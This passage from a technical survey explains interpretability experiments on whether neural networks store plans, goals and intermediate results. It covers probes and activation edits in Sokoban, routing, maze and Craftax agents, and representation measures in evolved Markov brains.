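A shortage of neurons therefore made the answers noisier without changing how the network computed them. It wasn't the reason for the sharing either, because networks with more than 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, also spread every pair over all of them. Weight decay favours this, since many small weights incur a smaller penalty than a few large ones. The solution broke down only from about ten active inputs, especially with no more neurons than inputs. Some networks then stopped computing the pairs and output roughly 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ), which is higher when both inputs are on but also wrong when only one is.

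Newgas worked this out by reading the weights, without probes or interventions on activations. In one control, Newgas froze the first layer at random values, and the output layer could still read off the pairs in much the same way. All the pairs were thus approximately decodable from a layer that had learned nothing about them, so a successful probe doesn't show that a layer has learned to compute what the probe detects.

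The pairs are also the network's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would do with an optional intermediate result when it has too few neurons. The counting networks come closer to testing this, but narrowing their hidden state mainly made the count harder to isolate with a rotation. The economic hypothesis still needs an experiment that gives a network both an easy and a hard optional result, then gradually reduces its neurons.

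### Rewarding storage directly

An experimenter can also train a network to hold a chosen variable at a chosen place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced *interchange intervention training* for this in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. It adds the swap test to the loss:

$$L = \sum_x \ell\big(N(x), H(x)\big) + \sum_{(b,s)} \ell\big(N_{\text{swap}}(b,s),\, H_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\big)$$

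N is the network, H is the algorithm it should follow, and ℓ is the error between their outputs. To make one neuron of the three-digit adder hold a + b, we would train the network to output 9 when we copy that neuron's value from a run on the source input 2, 4, 7 into the run on 1, 2, 3. Unlike DAS, this method changes the network's weights until the swaps produce the intended outputs.

A simpler approach is to add an output that reports a + b from the chosen neuron. This makes the sum decodable from that neuron, but the network could still compute its main answer without using it. The swap loss penalises this, because an answer that bypasses the neuron doesn't change when a swap should change it. In tests on images and language, Geiger and colleagues found that their method made networks follow the intended algorithm more closely than extra outputs or extra training data did.

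These results rest on interventions, but the networks were trained to pass them, so testing on swaps held out from training matters even more than usual. The results show that a network can store a variable when the loss requires it, but not whether ordinary training would have led it to do so. If it wouldn't have, the reason is probably not a lack of ability.

Rewarding the intermediate result, without specifying how the network should use it, can also be enough to make the network store and reuse it. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) studied two-step chains whose links are given in the input. Networks generalised to new chains when they were trained on both the intermediate and the final answer, with links that kept changing, but not when they were trained only on single steps, or from scratch only on final answers. Swapping the activity at one position, where the first stage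 had processed the question, redirected the final answer, while swaps at the positions of the links did not. This shows that the second stage read the first stage's result instead of deriving it again from the input.

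## Plans and goals in small reinforcement-learning agents

In *reinforcement learning*, a network called the agent chooses actions in an environment, such as a game, and training makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. Agents are a useful case for the economic hypothesis because two of their possible intermediate results, plans and goals, can require very different amounts of computation. A plan can take a long search to work out and then guide many moves, so storing it would save a lot of computation. A goal that never changes during training requires no computation, and the agent doesn't need to represent it as a variable because the weights can favour the actions that lead to it.

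### A plan for every square

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays this game. The agent has three LSTM layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs through the layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It trained on 250 million moves, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure.

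A recurrent network has to store whatever it needs from inputs it won't receive again, but this agent receives the whole board at every step. It could plan from scratch before each move, or react without any plan.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of labels for individual squares. The *box push direction* label gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never". If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and then up onto a target, the squares along the route are labelled "right", "right" and "up", and the target is labelled "never". The *agent approach direction* label gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never". Both labels depend on the agent's later moves, so nobody can assign them until the game is over.

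Linear probes predicted a square's labels from the 32 numbers that a layer holds for it. Most squares have the label "never", so always predicting it would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score in which every label counts equally. The layer probes did far better than probes given the raw board, but that baseline is easy to beat, because a linear probe given only one square, or nine, can't determine where the boxes have to go. More informatively, adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but the layer probes hardly at all, so the agent's forecast for a square is available at that square's own place in the network.

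When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the paths seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one level, the first path would have pushed a box down a short corridor and blocked the agent's way. Within a few ticks, a longer path that worked replaced the first one. These are selected examples from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so they illustrate a search procedure but do not show how often the agent uses it.

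They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well. This is good evidence that the agent carries something useful from step to step. The board didn't change while the agent waited, so an agent that started afresh at each step would have ended every step with the same plan. The agent may carry the plan itself or other partial results from which it builds the plan.

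### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent acts on the plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. The probe for a label k has a vector of weights $w_k$, and they added this vector to the activations g at square (x, y):

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built levels with a short and a long route to the solution. In some, the agent could walk either way to the boxes. In others, it could push one box either way to a target. The agent normally takes the short route. The edit added the vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. As a control, Bush and colleagues added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length:

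| Edit | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route | Random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, but their success varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. In a level with only two routes, anything that disrupts the agent's choice of the short one may make it take the long one. This may also explain some of the trained vectors' success. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

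The edits show that the agent uses the plan, but they are weaker evidence that it stores the plan. Bush and colleagues added the "never" vectors again at every step, so the experiment did not test whether the edited plan would last without them. The agent might otherwise have restored the short route, much as later layers of the Othello network restored the colour of an edited square. A single edit before the first move, followed by normal play, would test storage directly.

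The plan also appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to benefit from waiting. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode the plan, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved if it first stood still for five steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, and extra time helped reliably only once the plan was fairly easy to decode. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits.

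In an appendix, they report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, a standard image-processing design without recurrence. It can't carry a plan from one move to the next, so if it plans, it has to plan again before every move.

### Future choices in routing solvers

A similar contrast between storage and recomputation appears in networks that plan delivery routes. In the travelling salesman problem, a solver must visit every city once and return to the start by the shortest route it can find. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) examines three transformers that build a route one city at a time. Two, AM and POMO, were trained by reinforcement learning. Each has a large encoder, which processes the map once, and a one-layer decoder, which picks each city. The third, LEHD, was trained on example solutions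 and has a one-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder.

LEHD's decoder starts again at every step from the start city, the current city and the unvisited ones. It has no hidden state in which to keep a plan. Askari and colleagues nevertheless found information about later choices in it. For each number of steps ahead, a linear probe gave every unvisited city a score, and the top-scoring city counted as the prediction of LEHD's own later choice. With 100 cities, the probes on the second-to-last decoder layer had these accuracies:

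| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Only if the next city isn't the nearest | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

The second row rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe relies on LEHD always going to the nearest city. Other geometric clues could still help the probe, since cities visited soon in a good route tend to be close by. For AM and POMO, accuracy fell sharply after the first step.

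To test use, Askari and colleagues took LEHD's two favourite next cities, a and a′, and let the network continue from a′ to see where it would go. They then returned to the original decision and strengthened the probe's signal at the second to fifth cities of that alternative route, without touching a or a′. If z is the network's score for a city before the edit and z′ the score after it, the effect is

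$$\Delta G = \big[z'(a') - z'(a)\big] - \big[z(a') - z(a)\big]$$

Suppose a and a′ score 5.0 and 4.0 before the edit, and 4.8 and 4.3 after it. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5, so ΔG is 0.5, but the network still chooses a. The edits shifted LEHD's preference towards a′, while edits in random directions or to cities much further along the route left it nearly unchanged. The patched vectors stayed fairly close to the originals (cosine similarity 0.97). LEHD's next choice therefore depends on information about the choices after it, though a shift in preference is weaker evidence than the complete changes of route in Sokoban.

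In a second experiment, Askari and colleagues moved the cities themselves, bringing the later cities of the alternative route closer together. LEHD's preference again shifted towards that route, and POMO's shifted much less. The experiment included only decisions in which the second choice already had a probability above 20%.

LEHD appears to work out several moves, use them to choose one, and then work them out again. This repetition would be wasteful on an ordinary computer, but LEHD's design makes it unavoidable and its loss doesn't penalise it. Comparing LEHD with AM and POMO can't show which part of the design matters, because the networks were also trained differently.

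Askari and colleagues also summarise other work on Sokoban by Taufeeque and colleagues, who read a recurrent network's actions about 50 steps in advance and changed its behaviour by editing the hidden state. In 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues traced the plan to separate channels for different directions, which extend a path from both ends. This agrees with the search that Bush and colleagues inferred from their examples, and is based on a more detailed account of the circuit.

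### When a goal is a variable

A thermostat shows how a network can pursue a goal without representing it. Let T be the room's temperature, and let one neuron turn on the heating and another the cooling:

$$\text{heat} = \max(0,\,20 - T), \qquad \text{cool} = \max(0,\,T - 20)$$

The network keeps the room at 20 degrees, but this target is a constant in the weights and no activation holds it. Because the target is the same in every run, researchers can't train a probe for it or change it with an interchange intervention. They can still make the network keep the room at 17 degrees by adding 3 to the activation that carries T. The activation is then 3 degrees above the room's actual temperature, while the target is still 20.

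If the thermostat has a dial, and the network computes max(0, d − T) from its setting d, the target is a variable that an experimenter can change. The start city is a similar target in a routing problem, since the route has to end there and it differs from problem to problem. Askari and colleagues replaced its representation in LEHD with that of a city already visited, then measured how many of the remaining cities could be matched in the same order on the old and new routes. The share was 77% when the replacement lay in nearly the same direction from the current city, and 39% when it lay in nearly the opposite direction. In the second case, 54% of the cities could be matched in reverse order. POMO kept about 96% of the original order in both cases. LEHD evidently uses the start city to choose its route, although it didn't have to derive this destination because the start city is part of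 its input.

### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent whose training left its goal ambiguous. The agent, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, receives a picture of a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

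In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, to predict which way the agent would go with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was a short straight-line distance from that point, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for path length.

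The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, and checked the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information. The 40% includes any change of move, even one that doesn't lead towards the new location. We also shouldn't expect 100%, because the same first move often leads to both locations.

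A cruder edit, setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value, also often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the route, so a route of two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36 = 0.6. Averaged over all the squares of small mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The agent was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top-right corner.

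The channels represent where the cheese is, which is only part of having it as a goal, though Mini and colleagues describe them as representations of a goal. The edit resembles adding 3 to the thermostat's reading, because the agent still approaches cheese and only the apparent location changes. In another experiment that fits this interpretation, the researchers computed the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted it from the agent's activations. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if it couldn't see any. Adding the difference did not change how often it went for the cheese.

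The cheese is visible in the picture at every step, and finding it takes little computation. The network still represents and uses its location, which is evidence against the idea that networks skip easy results. But the network doesn't have to store the location between moves, because it can find the cheese again in the next picture. The preference for the corner is a good candidate for a goal built into the weights, since the reward was in that region throughout training. However, nobody has found this preference in the weights, and the position of the reachable corner can vary between mazes.

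### Rewards in activations and in weights

An informal investigation posted on an online forum looked for goals in a larger agent, a transformer with about five million parameters that plays Craftax. In this two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, players earn rewards for achievements such as gathering resources and making tools. The overall reward never changes, but a player may pursue different subgoals at different times.

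Linear probes predicted likely subgoals accurately from the agent's activations, but probes that read only the current observation did equally well. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations, as was done in Sokoban, didn't make the agent pursue other subgoals.

Changing the weights worked much better. The investigator trained copies of the agent further on altered rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, then copied some of the retrained weights into the original agent. Replacing 500 to 50,000 of the five million weights (0.01% to 1%) made the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

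The investigator concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which retraining can strengthen, and no general planner that could take any goal as input. This is plausible, since each reward needed its own transplant. But the transplant shows where retraining can install a preference, and the original preference may be stored elsewhere. For example, we could change the thermostat's target by retraining either the constant 20 or a weight that rescales T. If retraining the weight worked, that wouldn't mean the target had been stored there.

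The failed search in the activations shows even less about whether the agent represents its subgoals. In Craftax, the surroundings and the player's inventory usually make it clear what to do next. Probes could therefore usually decode a subgoal from either the observation or the activations, so we would expect equal scores whether or not the agent represents it. The failure to steer the agent is better evidence, but it covers only the directions that the probes found. The agent may use other directions, or hold copies of the subgoal that the edit missed.

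A search for an internal representation of the goal would be more likely to succeed if the same observation could occur under different goals. An experimenter could train one agent on several rewards and announce the current one only at the start of each game, so that the agent would have to treat the goal as a variable. Making the announcement harder to interpret, for example by replacing a plain label with a sum, would also test the economic hypothesis. A transformer could either store the interpreted goal or interpret the announcement again before each move.

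### Evolved Markov brains

The comparison with probes of the raw observation has a precursor in work on much smaller networks. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, defined representation as information about the environment that a network's internal states contain beyond what its sensors currently show. With E for the environment, M for the internal states and S for the sensors, they measured it in bits as

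$$R = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M)$$

where H is the uncertainty about E that remains once we know the quantities after the bar. Suppose the sensors register nothing, and a falling block is equally likely to be large or small. The uncertainty is 1 bit. A neuron that recorded the block's size earlier removes it, so R is 1. A neuron that only copies the sensors removes nothing, so R is 0.

In one task, an agent at the bottom of a 20-by-20 world has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fall diagonally, and the agent's four sensors have a gap in the middle, so a large and a small block can produce the same reading. To succeed, the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments, so it has to store something.

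The agent's controller, a "Markov brain", had 16 on-off nodes connected by logic gates. Four were sensors, ten were internal, and two moved the agent. Marstaller and colleagues evolved the controllers rather than training them by gradient descent. They started with 100 random controllers, copied the more successful ones more often, introduced random mutations, and repeated this for 10,000 generations. They ran this process 200 times, and did the same with 16-node neural networks.

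On average, R rose along with performance over the generations, and it rose more in the Markov brains than in the neural networks. Of the 200 runs, 18 produced a Markov brain that handled all 80 starting positions correctly, while the best neural network handled 77. The internal states contained more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present. An agent needs roughly two steps to tell which way a block is moving. Over the generations, the Markov brains' movements came to depend less on the latest sensor readings.

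Across the final Markov brains, higher R correlated with better performance (rank correlation 0.55). The neural networks showed no such relationship (−0.10), even though they also improved. This may be partly because Marstaller and colleagues reduced each neuron's continuous value to whether it was below zero, so 0.2 and 0.9 counted as the same state. Dividing the scale in two like this can hide much of the information a neuron holds. They argue that the reduction introduces no bias, but their argument applies to fine divisions of the scale.

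R doesn't show whether the agent uses the information, because a node that recorded the block's size would raise R even if nothing read it. Marstaller and colleagues could identify nodes that didn't matter by fixing them on or off, but testing what a node represents would require replacing its state with one from another run. If we copied the internal states from a run with a small block into a run with a large one, at a moment when the sensors read the same in both, an agent that relies on the stored size should move to catch the large block, which it ought to avoid.
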